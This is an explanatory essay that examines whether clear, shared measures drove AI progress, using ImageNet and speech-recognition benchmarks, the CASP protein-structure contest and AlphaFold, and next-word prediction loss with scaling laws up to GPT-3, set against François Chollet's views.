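Image recognition developed similarly in less than a decade. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that online workers had labelled by content. From 2010, a yearly contest used part of it. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, from breeds of dog to kitchen utensils, and the organisers withheld the labels of the test photographs. Since a photograph may show several things, a program could make five guesses for each one. Its top-five error was the percentage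 of photographs for which none of the guesses matched the label.

| Year | Winner's top-five error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

For comparison, Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015) that a person who had practised on the categories had an error rate of 5.1%.

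AlexNet, a deep neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won in 2012. The runner-up used the established approach of hand-designed features and had an error rate of about 26%, no better than the 2011 winner. Since every team had the same photographs and the same scoring measure, AlexNet's advantage came from its method and hardware. It was a type of network known since the 1980s, trained on two graphics cards built for video games. A good measure and a great deal of data had been available for two years without producing a breakthrough.

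In both speech and vision, the score led researchers to adopt a new idea unusually quickly, though it did not supply the idea. Chollet had hoped that a clear target would draw attention to promising approaches that researchers would otherwise dismiss, and computer vision is a good example. Most specialists in the field thought little of neural networks in 2011. A neural network's ten-point lead on a test they all accepted was hard to explain away, and within a year most entrants were using neural networks themselves.

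The gains also extended beyond the contest. Kornblith, Shlens and Le found in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019) that networks with higher ImageNet scores also tended to do better on twelve other image collections after further training on them, with a correlation of 0.96. However, starting from ImageNet training helped little on some collections of very similar objects. This is more transfer than AlphaZero's networks showed, but it is still only from recognising some pictures to recognising others.

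### Did researchers just learn the test?

Thousands of researchers tuned their programs against the same ImageNet photographs for years. Some programs must have scored well partly by luck, and researchers kept the ones that scored well. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have been luck, in which case it would vanish on new photographs of the same kind. Statisticians call this overfitting to the test set.

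Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and ran dozens of existing programs on them. Accuracy, counting only each program's first guess, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, roughly as much as the field had gained in five years.

The programs ranked in almost the same order on the new photographs as on the old ones, and each point of lead on the old photographs became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new ones. This suggests that overfitting doesn't explain the lower scores, although it seems to at first. If researchers had merely been fitting their programs to the old test, the most recent and most heavily tuned programs should have lost the most.

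Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Their difficulty depended on how many online workers had agreed that a photograph showed the object in its label. When the researchers chose photographs with more agreement, the drop in accuracy shrank to about 3 points, and with the clearest photographs accuracy rose a little. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues found a statistical reason why the new set was harder. Recht's team had estimated the agreement for each photograph from only a few workers, so some ambiguous photographs looked clear by chance and got into the new set. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on average unexplained. Some of that remainder may be overfitting, but the whole remainder is small compared with the progress since 2012.

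Kaggle's contests allow a broader check. During a contest, entrants can see their scores on one part of the test data as often as the rules allow. Their scores on a second part, hidden until the end, decide the winners. If entrants had overfitted to the visible part, their scores would drop on the hidden one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. This study and the ImageNet one are not fully independent, because several researchers worked on both, but the Kaggle data cover many subjects and the work of thousands of outside entrants.

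In speech recognition, as with ImageNet, improvements carried over to other test sets better than scores did. In 2017, IBM's team worried that its usual test, Switchboard, had been overused, so it also tested on four sets of recordings that had not been used for more than a decade. A series of improvements to one of its networks cut errors by 10% on Switchboard and by 8% to 12% on the four older sets. In 2021, Tüske and colleagues reported tuning some settings on the standard test, then checked the results on five other sets. Combining four models gave a lower error rate than their best single model on all five. But the error rates on those sets ranged from 4.6% to 9.0%, compared with 4.3% on the set they had tuned on.

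### Why the order survives

Statistical theory had suggested that reuse could be much more harmful. Suppose researchers choose k models before anyone looks at the test, and score each on n items drawn at random. With a probability of 95%, every model's score will then be within

√(ln(40k) / 2n)

of its true accuracy on items of that kind. For 50,000 photographs, this is 0.6 percentage points for one model and only 1.3 for a million models. Testing many models does little harm as long as nobody uses the results to design the next one.

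But researchers do use the results, so the guarantee fails. For example, a cheat could score about 60% on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions without reading any of them. The cheat submits 1,000 sets of random answers, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among the sets.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the Kaggle study, gives two partial explanations for the puzzle in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). First, unlike the cheat, researchers mostly pay attention to results that beat the record and build on those, so they learn much less about the test than the number of attempts suggests. Hardt and Avrim Blum proved in 2015 that a leaderboard stays accurate for a very large number of entries if it reveals a new score only when that score clearly beats the previous best. Second, competing models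 resemble one another and tend to fail on the same items. If an unusually easy set of photographs raises all their scores by two points, their order does not change.

Hardt concludes that a benchmark's rankings deserve more trust than its scores. A program that beats another on a benchmark will probably beat it on new data too, though a program that scored 95% may not be 95% accurate there. This is encouraging for Chollet's advice, but the results only concern models that never saw the test items in training. Developers of language models often can't be sure that theirs didn't, because they train them on text from much of the web.

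### When the conditions change

Chollet says it is well known that Kaggle's winning models are often too specialised to deploy, but he gives no data. The Kaggle study does not refute him, because it tested the effect of reusing a test set, and its hidden items came from the same source as the visible ones. A model that predicts hospital admissions may do equally well on the visible and hidden parts of one hospital's records and then fail at a hospital with different patients and different forms.

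A contest can also disappoint for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Netflix paid $1 million to the team that best predicted its customers' film ratings but never used the winning algorithm.

In speech recognition, changing the conditions does far more damage than reusing a test. Saon and colleagues noted in 2017 that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appeared in the training data, some in up to eight other calls, and that their models were very good at memorising voices. Almost all the training calls were between strangers, who speak more formally than friends. IBM's error rate nearly doubled from Switchboard to CallHome, while the best human transcriber's rose by only a third.

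Commercial products show the same weakness. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three leading commercial recognisers on real conversations and a public benchmark, and found error rates well above the best published results. Two advanced recognisers still had trouble with the spontaneous conversations collected for *CASPER* (2025), which attributes the difficulty to hesitations, informal phrasing and references to things said much earlier, all rare in the training data. *Lost in Transcription* compared seven popular services on clear recordings without background noise, and the worst, Google Meet, got an average of 31% of words wrong. The study was looking for a bad example and included non-standard accents, so the figure is a poor guide to typical users' error rates, but it is much higher than the Switchboard records alone would suggest.

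The common task method can deal with such failures if someone collects the right recordings. Switchboard exposed the gap between read speech and conversation, and researchers used scores on it to narrow that gap. This works one condition at a time, and only for conditions somebody has thought to record. Chollet wants systems that cope with situations their makers did not foresee, and nobody can collect test recordings for those in advance.

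### What shared scores leave out

Church has praised Wayne's work more warmly than almost anyone, but he also worries about its consequences. In *Emerging Trends* (2022), he and Valia Kordoni argue that chasing record scores displaces more promising work, such as collaboration with other disciplines and cooperation between competitors. They also fear that it encourages claims of superhuman performance, which could lead to disappointment and another collapse in funding. Wayne introduced scores to protect the field from Pierce's charge of glamour and deceit, but Church and Kordoni think that scores can now be a source of glamour.

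The word error rate can hide a fault that matters to users. Xiong and colleagues found that their system made much the same mistakes as people, except that it confused "uh-huh", which speakers use to tell the other person to go on, with "um", which they use to ask for time to think. Confusing the two can turn a hesitation into agreement, but it counts as one error, the same as writing "a" for "the", so a laboratory that wants a record score has no more reason to fix one mistake than the other.

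It is harder to show that a shared score has steered a whole field away from better ideas, because nobody can see the research that didn't happen. Donoho, an enthusiast for challenges, gives one of the better reasons to suspect it. He cites later work suggesting that other designs, easier to explain mathematically and needing much less computing power, could have matched AlexNet's gain in 2012, but nobody entered one. AlexNet won, and companies spent billions of dollars and hired thousands of people to develop its descendants.

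## Protein structure prediction: a clear measure that waited decades for success

Speech and image recognition kept improving, though unevenly, once researchers used a common score. Protein structure prediction has had a common test, stricter than ImageNet, since 1994. Yet success on the hardest proteins took more than 24 years, and scores hardly rose for at least a decade of that time.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its chain folds around a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the pocket's shape lets the iron pick up and release oxygen.

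Biologists can easily read a protein's amino acid sequence from its gene. Finding its shape takes far more work, because they usually have to purify the protein, crystallize it and measure how the crystals scatter X-rays. A program that predicted the shape from the sequence would save that effort. In principle the sequence is often enough, since many proteins fold by themselves. But even if each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that the problem went unsolved for half a century despite sustained efforts.

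### A test without an answer key

The common test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they are about to determine or have determined but not yet published. Research groups then submit predicted structures, typically within three weeks, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The rules of CASP (2026) bar assessors from competing in the category they judge.

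For three decades, CASP has met Chollet's condition that test items be unseen. Unlike ImageNet, it uses new items each round, and its organisers have collected 1,300 proteins and other targets over 16 rounds. But one round's targets may be harder than another's, so small changes in scores between rounds are weak evidence of whether methods have improved.

CASP's main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted chain over the real one as closely as it can and measures how far each amino acid is from its true position. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

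GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. Suppose a chain has ten amino acids, and a prediction misplaces them by 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5, 3.6, 5, 7.5 and 12 Å. Three are within 1 Å, five within 2 Å, seven within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å, so the score is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60. The last amino acid could be 50 Å out of place without lowering the score, so a loose end of the chain doesn't ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers a score of about 90 comparable with experimental results.

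### The long wait

If a protein has a close relative whose structure is known, a program can use the relative as a template. Entrants did this quite well even in the earliest rounds, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*. The hardest targets, which CASP calls free modelling, have no detectable relative of this kind, and early predictions for them were very poor. Researchers later learned to assemble chains from short fragments of known structures, which gave good models of small proteins, but then progress slowed. By DeepMind's count, the best team's median score on free-modelling targets never rose much above 40 between 2006 and 2016.

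In 2018, DeepMind first entered CASP with AlphaFold, and its median score on the hardest targets was about 59. The next two teams scored about 52, so several groups had improved at once. CASP counts 2018 as the first year programs got the overall fold of most proteins right. Two years later, AlphaFold 2, a largely new design, had a median score of 87 on free-modelling targets and an average of 88 over 96 targets of all kinds. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* equates that average to a typical error of about 1.5 Å, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

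CASP's procedure stayed much the same throughout, GDT_TS had been in use since about 2000, and the field accepted both. If a clear measure were enough, scores should have risen steadily from the start. They didn't, so something else must explain the timing. Many of the field's advances first appeared at CASP, so a defender of Chollet could reply that the measure worked slowly, by helping researchers pick out the better ideas in each round. But that doesn't explain why the best team's score rose more in the four years after 2016 than in the ten years before.

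### What changed

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures, grew from roughly 3,000 entries when CASP began to more than 170,000 in 2020.

The supply of protein sequences grew much faster, and sequences contain a clue to structure. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit, and a matching mutation in the other can restore it. Across thousands of related proteins from different species, the two positions tend to change together, so a program that compares the sequences can infer which parts of the chain touch without simulating physics. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that the biologist Martin Steinegger suggested that DeepMind use a huge database of metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA in samples such as soil and seawater.

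Deep learning made better use of both kinds of data. AlphaFold 2 lines up a protein's sequence with the sequences of related proteins and keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain. Its neural network repeatedly passes information between the sequences and the table, then turns the result into coordinates. AlphaFold 2 feeds the predicted structure back through the network several times to refine it. DeepMind trained the network for a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, which was modest for a large AI company but a lot for most university groups.

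The 2020 round helps to separate these causes because every entrant faced the same targets and could use the same public archive. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares six entrants by TM-score, another measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and exceeds 0.5 when a prediction has roughly the right fold. On the 23 free-modelling targets, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84, while the next best entrant, from David Baker's group, averaged 0.61. The Protein Data Bank had also grown by less than a fifth since 2018. The last jump therefore came mainly from DeepMind's method and resources. In 1994, however, the same method would have had few structures and even fewer related sequences to learn from.

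### What the measure contributed

The measure mattered most once the new methods arrived. DeepMind was new to biology and had an obvious interest in announcing a success, but because of CASP, nobody had to rely on the company's own claims. Lupas and his colleagues, among the 2020 assessors, found many of AlphaFold 2's models "essentially indistinguishable" from experimental structures. Academics had already taken the 2018 result seriously. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, reported a "broad sense of existential angst" among them. As with AlexNet, rivals soon adopted the winning approach. By 2024, the large majority of methods at CASP incorporated some version of AlphaFold.

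Having an exact right answer also gave DeepMind something to train on, although the objective function was not GDT_TS. GDT_TS counts the amino acids within fixed distances of their true positions, so moving one from 3.5 Å to 3 Å away doesn't change the score, and a training algorithm can't use the score to detect the improvement. DeepMind used a smoother measure of error, which falls as the predicted atoms move closer to their true positions. Both measures depend on experimental structures, so the archive supplied both the training examples and the standard for judging predictions, much as the rules of Go do for a program learning to play.

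The high-scoring predictions also proved useful to biologists. AlphaFold 2's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Predicted structures are now sometimes accurate enough to reveal mistakes in experiments, and an assessor in the 2024 round used predicted structures to suggest improvements to three experimental ones.

### Complexes, RNA, drugs and moving proteins

GDT_TS now hardly separates the best systems on single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the median of the best scores has been above 90 since 2020 and barely changed between 2022 and 2024. They attribute the plateau to the limited precision of the experiments. Most of the lower scores are for proteins of more than 500 amino acids.

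CASP's organisers have responded by looking for harder targets. Their rule of thumb for 2026 was that a structure probably doesn't belong in the contest if AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, can model it well. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 round. But rankings don't measure how much the field has improved, so the 2024 scores remain the better guide.

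Proteins usually work in groups, and predicting how several fit together is harder than predicting the structure of one. Entrants produced high-quality models for about 8% of such complexes in 2020 and 40% in 2022, after they had adapted AlphaFold 2. In 2024, the leading teams still predicted only slightly more than half to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies attached to their targets are especially difficult. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* links the lower accuracy to a missing evolutionary signal. AlphaFold 2 relies mainly on matching mutations that proteins accumulate over millions of years, but an immune system makes new antibodies within one lifetime, so an antibody and its target haven't accumulated them.

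RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, is the most useful comparison with proteins. It also folds, assessors can score it in the same way, and by 2022 researchers had the deep learning methods that had worked for proteins. On the 42 RNA targets of 2024, almost every prediction made without a template was poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Programs usually found the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks but missed the unusual ones. Miao (2026), in *RNA Puzzles*, lists those unusual pairings and the molecule's overall arrangement among the persistent failures of recent programs. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of training structures, since the Protein Data Bank added only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024, but they concede that RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

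In drug design, chemists need to know where a small molecule attaches to a protein and how tightly. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 predicted the position with a median error of just over 1 Å, which is accurate enough for chemists about half the time. But the proteins were well-known drug targets, and such programs do much worse on unfamiliar combinations of protein and molecule. Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the measured strengths, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Giving predictors the experimental structures didn't improve these results, so even a perfect structure wouldn't have been enough to predict how tightly the molecules bind.

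More data seems to help with the first. Inc. Russia reports that five drug companies contributed 20,167 private structures to train OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3. The retrained program was highly accurate on more than half of 1,056 test structures, up from about a third. The program was otherwise the same, so the extra data probably caused the improvement. The work hasn't yet been peer reviewed, and outsiders can't freely test the result.

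Proteins that move fit Chollet's explanation better. Many proteins switch between several shapes, and some parts never settle into one. In 2024, CASP had ten targets with distinct alternative shapes. Assessors judged five of them partial successes, but entrants accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one. Scoring is also uncertain, because a prediction that matches no known shape may be wrong or may be a real shape that no experiment has observed. For one flexible piece of protein, the predictions that best fitted one kind of measurement ranked low on another. Poor measurement and poor results go together here, but data is also scarce, so it is hard to say how much a better score would help.

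### Folding by general-purpose AI

AlphaFold's skill is narrow in that it can't discuss a protein or write a program. Late in 2026, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could do the same task. Twelve coding agents, language models that write and run their own software, had to predict the structures of CASP's 2024 targets without help from other neural networks. The best had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without. On targets with no template, the agents scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3. The correct structures could have been in the models' training data, but the low score without databases suggests that the agents couldn't just recall them.

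Training on the narrow task may still produce broader abilities. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, taught a chat model to predict how proteins fold about as accurately as some specialised programs. The model also achieved leading results at predicting what proteins do, and interventions on its internal states showed that it used the folded structure to make these predictions. This transfer from structure to function is broader than any AlphaZero's networks could make, but it stays within protein biology.

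### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

A clear measure was not sufficient for success. CASP had one for 24 years before the breakthroughs began, and RNA researchers have had both a measure and deep learning without comparable success. We can't conclude from this case that a measure was unnecessary, because every success came with one. But the known structures mattered more than the contest. Biologists would have determined structures without CASP because they needed them for their own work, and DeepMind could have trained on those structures and checked its predictions against new ones. Without the structures, it would have had no examples to train on and no way to measure accuracy.

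CASP therefore helped, but it has not been shown to be necessary. It let outsiders compete on equal terms, made their success believable and showed everyone else which method to copy. Chollet recommends the same kind of fair, unseen test for general intelligence. Researchers could build a sound test and still wait decades for the data or the method needed to score well on it.

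## Predicting the next word: a narrow measure that produced broad ability

AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining. A language model can learn from any text, because its task is to predict the next word and the text already contains the answer. A computer can score each prediction as automatically as the result of a Go game, and the measure looks just as narrow. Yet models trained this way could also translate, answer questions and do arithmetic, although nobody had scored them on those tasks during training. This success is the hardest to reconcile with Chollet's view that precise measures had worked only in narrow contexts.

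### Scoring a prediction

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Its score, the cross-entropy loss, depends only on the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(word | the words before it)

N is the number of words. Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their losses are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, here 2² = 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better for both average loss and perplexity. The loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, since a word the model gave a probability of 1/1,000 has a loss of about 10 bits. It also penalizes hedging, because the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities.

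In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different developers split text into tokens differently. Comparing models fairly therefore means dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, or in characters.

The same number measures compression. A good compressor gives likely words short codes and unlikely words long ones. At best, a word with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits, and arithmetic coding comes very close to this limit. A model's total loss on a text is therefore the size of the smallest file it could compress the text to, not counting the model itself.

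### What a low loss requires

Learning grammar is an easy way for a model to reduce its loss. After "the keys to the old cabinet", a model that has learned to match the verb to "keys" will give "are" a high probability and "is" a low one. Facts also help, since a model that has learned where Canberra is can put nearly all its probability on "Australia" after "Canberra is the capital of". Other words require calculation. If a train in a text leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes, a model that can add will give a high probability to an arrival time of 10:15. Once a model predicts the easy words well, its loss can fall further only if it gets better at predicting the harder ones.

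However, learning a harder but useful skill may barely reduce the loss. Suppose that one word in 1,000 depends on arithmetic and that learning to add cuts the loss on each of those words by five bits. The average loss falls by only 0.005 bits per word. The loss also favours imitation over truth. If most writers repeat a myth, a model that predicts the myth will score better than one that predicts the correct statement.

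### From Shannon to GPT-3

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, connected prediction with compression in 1948. In 1951 he had people guess English text one letter at a time, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If all letters and the space were equally likely, it would carry 4.75 bits. An exact measure of how well a person or machine predicts language has therefore existed for about as long as AI research.

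Marcus Hutter, who had helped to collect the 70 definitions of intelligence, made compression an explicit target for general AI in 2006. His prize now offers up to €500,000 for compressing a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, says that intelligence is a slippery concept but "file sizes are hard numbers", and its FAQ describes compression ratios as measures of intelligence. The record entry compresses the extract to about 110 megabytes, or roughly 0.9 bits per character. The organisers have paid out €29,945.

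This was close to what Chollet later recommended, an exact score meant to lead to general intelligence. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, although its files became convenient baselines for other researchers. The rules allow roughly one processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory. They also add the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file, so an entrant gains nothing by hiding the answers in the program. But this rule also shuts out large models. If a model is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte, it needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for the extra size. On a related benchmark with looser limits, a neural network with 56 million parameters, or adjustable weights, ranked first.

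OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 the year before. Its training text came from web pages, Wikipedia and books, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023). Until then, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of examples of each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues instead put an instruction or some examples into the text before the question and left the model's weights unchanged.

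On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without seeing any examples. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 got 64.3% right without examples and 71.2% with them. The higher score was a record for systems that answer without looking anything up, even those trained for the quiz. GPT-3 could also add three-digit numbers, unscramble words and use a new word in a sentence after reading its definition once. It struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

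### Scaling laws

OpenAI had reason to expect that a larger model would do better. A few months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data and training time weren't the limiting factor, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar laws held for data and computing power, and ten times as much computing, used optimally, lowered the loss by about 11%. These improvements were small for the expense, but predictable. Brown and colleagues cited the smooth trend, along with evidence that loss correlates with results on many tasks, as a reason to train GPT-3. The score helped to justify spending, as the word error rate did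 in speech recognition.

Later work changed the advice on how to spend it. By the 2020 formulas, a laboratory with ten times the computing power should have made its model about 5.4 times larger and used only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each. This meant that GPT-3 and other early models had seen too little text for their size. The usual formula since then is

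L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and researchers fit the other values to their experiments. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the terms. E is the loss of an ideal model, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of a network's limited size, and the third is the cost of limited training.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that researchers cannot yet fully rely on scaling laws to run experiments with little compute. Researchers had found the laws unreliable in small models and disagreed about how to count parameters. Lourie and colleagues found that the main problem was poor tuning of training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 settings per model size, but trying 256 gave them an accurate one from models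 of only 4 to 34 million parameters.

A scaling law is a curve fitted to a limited range of experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as a universal theorem. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss should follow a power law.

### Does a lower loss mean more ability?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how well 31 public models compressed text with their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression on recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on the same text. Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as compression improved, measured in fewer bits per character. The correlation between bits per character and average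 score was −0.93, and a model's score typically differed from the line by about 3 points.

Huang and colleagues call this a universal principle, but their results depend on the choice of text. The relationship was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. They also left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison because the models' training data seemed to include some of the benchmark questions. The study covered only fairly short texts and well-trained models that had not yet been further trained to follow instructions. The correlation also doesn't prove that compression produces ability, since laboratories with more computing power and better data can improve both.

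The straight-line relationship did not hold for programming. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested newer models on writing, explaining and repairing code in several languages. They gave every model a little extra training in the answer format so that formatting mistakes wouldn't distort the results. Compression then had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, so each bit saved went with a constant percentage increase in the score rather than a constant number of points. They chose the logarithm after comparing how well the curves fitted, so the exact shape needs testing on other models.

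Predictions for individual tasks are much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and fell, or got worse as the loss improved. When they compared models trained on two collections of web text, which collection seemed better for CoQA, a question-answering task, depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code.

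These results are compatible with the strong correlations for average scores, because irregularities in single tasks can cancel out. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies in which averages were easier to predict than many individual scores. An average can therefore rise reliably while nobody knows which skills the next model will gain. Some of the irregularity comes from scoring answers as right or wrong, since a model can give the correct answer more probability than earlier models did and still select another.

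The relationship is closest among models trained on the same text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models at different stages of training. Changing the training text shifted the relationship substantially. Changing the model's size made little or no difference, as did replacing a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, with a very different design called Mamba. One Mamba model's loss on the correct answers to a set of science questions fell steadily, but its accuracy on those questions never rose above chance.

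Citing that work, Lourie and colleagues assumed in 2026 that models with the same training text and the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody can say in advance what those abilities are. This assumption may not hold after further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), researchers varied a setting that keeps a network's weights small, then trained the models further on reasoning tasks. Models that started this further training with a lower loss usually reasoned better after it, but some did worse than models that had started with a higher loss.

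Loss can also be misleading when a task differs greatly from the training text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites research on molecules in which initial training made later results worse.

### Was the measure narrow?

The history of GPT-3 can be read in two ways. On one reading, training for a narrow goal produced general ability. OpenAI trained the model only to predict tokens, yet it also learned to translate and add. If this reading is right, researchers can build broad systems without first defining or measuring general intelligence, and Chollet's advice was unnecessary for at least this much progress.

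This broad ability wasn't entirely "free", because researchers were aiming for it. Brown and colleagues wanted language systems with the fluidity and generality of people, and they trained GPT-3 to test whether scale would bring them closer. They compared models of different sizes by their average score on 42 benchmarks. They didn't train the model on these scores, but used them to judge whether the approach was working. After models learn to predict text, developers now also train them with rewards for good answers, so the abilities of current systems don't come from next-word prediction alone.

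On the other reading, the measure was narrow only in form, because the breadth was in the data. The formula for cross-entropy isn't specific to language, and a network trained with it on records of chess games would learn to predict chess moves. Web text contains translations, sums, legal arguments and instructions for repairing bicycles, so a model that predicts it well has to handle a little of each. Kaplan and colleagues gave a similar reason for studying language, writing that most reasoning tasks can be expressed and evaluated in it. Their text came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three points, so a judgement about what was worth reading had entered the measure before training began.

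The second reading fits the evidence better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the network's design had little effect on how losses carried over to other tasks, but changing the training text had a substantial effect. Huang and colleagues needed text from a particular field to predict scores in that field. Next-word loss is more like a very large exam, with each subject weighted by how often people write about it, than like the score of a single game.

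On this reading, Chollet's explanation is partly right, because progress did follow a clear measure. But the reading contradicts his suggestion that researchers could define goals and measure progress only in a very narrow context, because Shannon's measure covered anything that people could write down. The measure was also not enough without more text, better network designs and companies willing to buy more computing. It existed for about seventy years before GPT-3, and the Hutter Prize offered money for better scores on it for the last fourteen.

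### Did scaling refute Chollet?

Chollet can accept all this and still deny that the models are general. In 2019, he held that machine learning had focused since the 1950s on local generalisation, the low end of his spectrum, where a system handles new examples of familiar tasks. He doubted that even the most advanced systems had gone further.

GPT-3 appeared six months later, and supporters of scaling could cite it as a counterexample. It performed tasks nobody had trained it to do, sometimes after a single example. Larger models also gained more from the same examples than smaller ones did, which looks like progress by Chollet's standard of learning efficiently. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that predicting the next word well enough requires understanding the reality that produced the text. If he is right, predicting only words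 does not limit a model's intelligence.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet still held that scaling made language models more skilled but not more intelligent. He described them as storing and recombining patterns from their training. At the end of that year, he accepted that OpenAI's o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. But he credited this to the work o3 did while answering, and maintained that enlarging the older models alone would not have achieved it.

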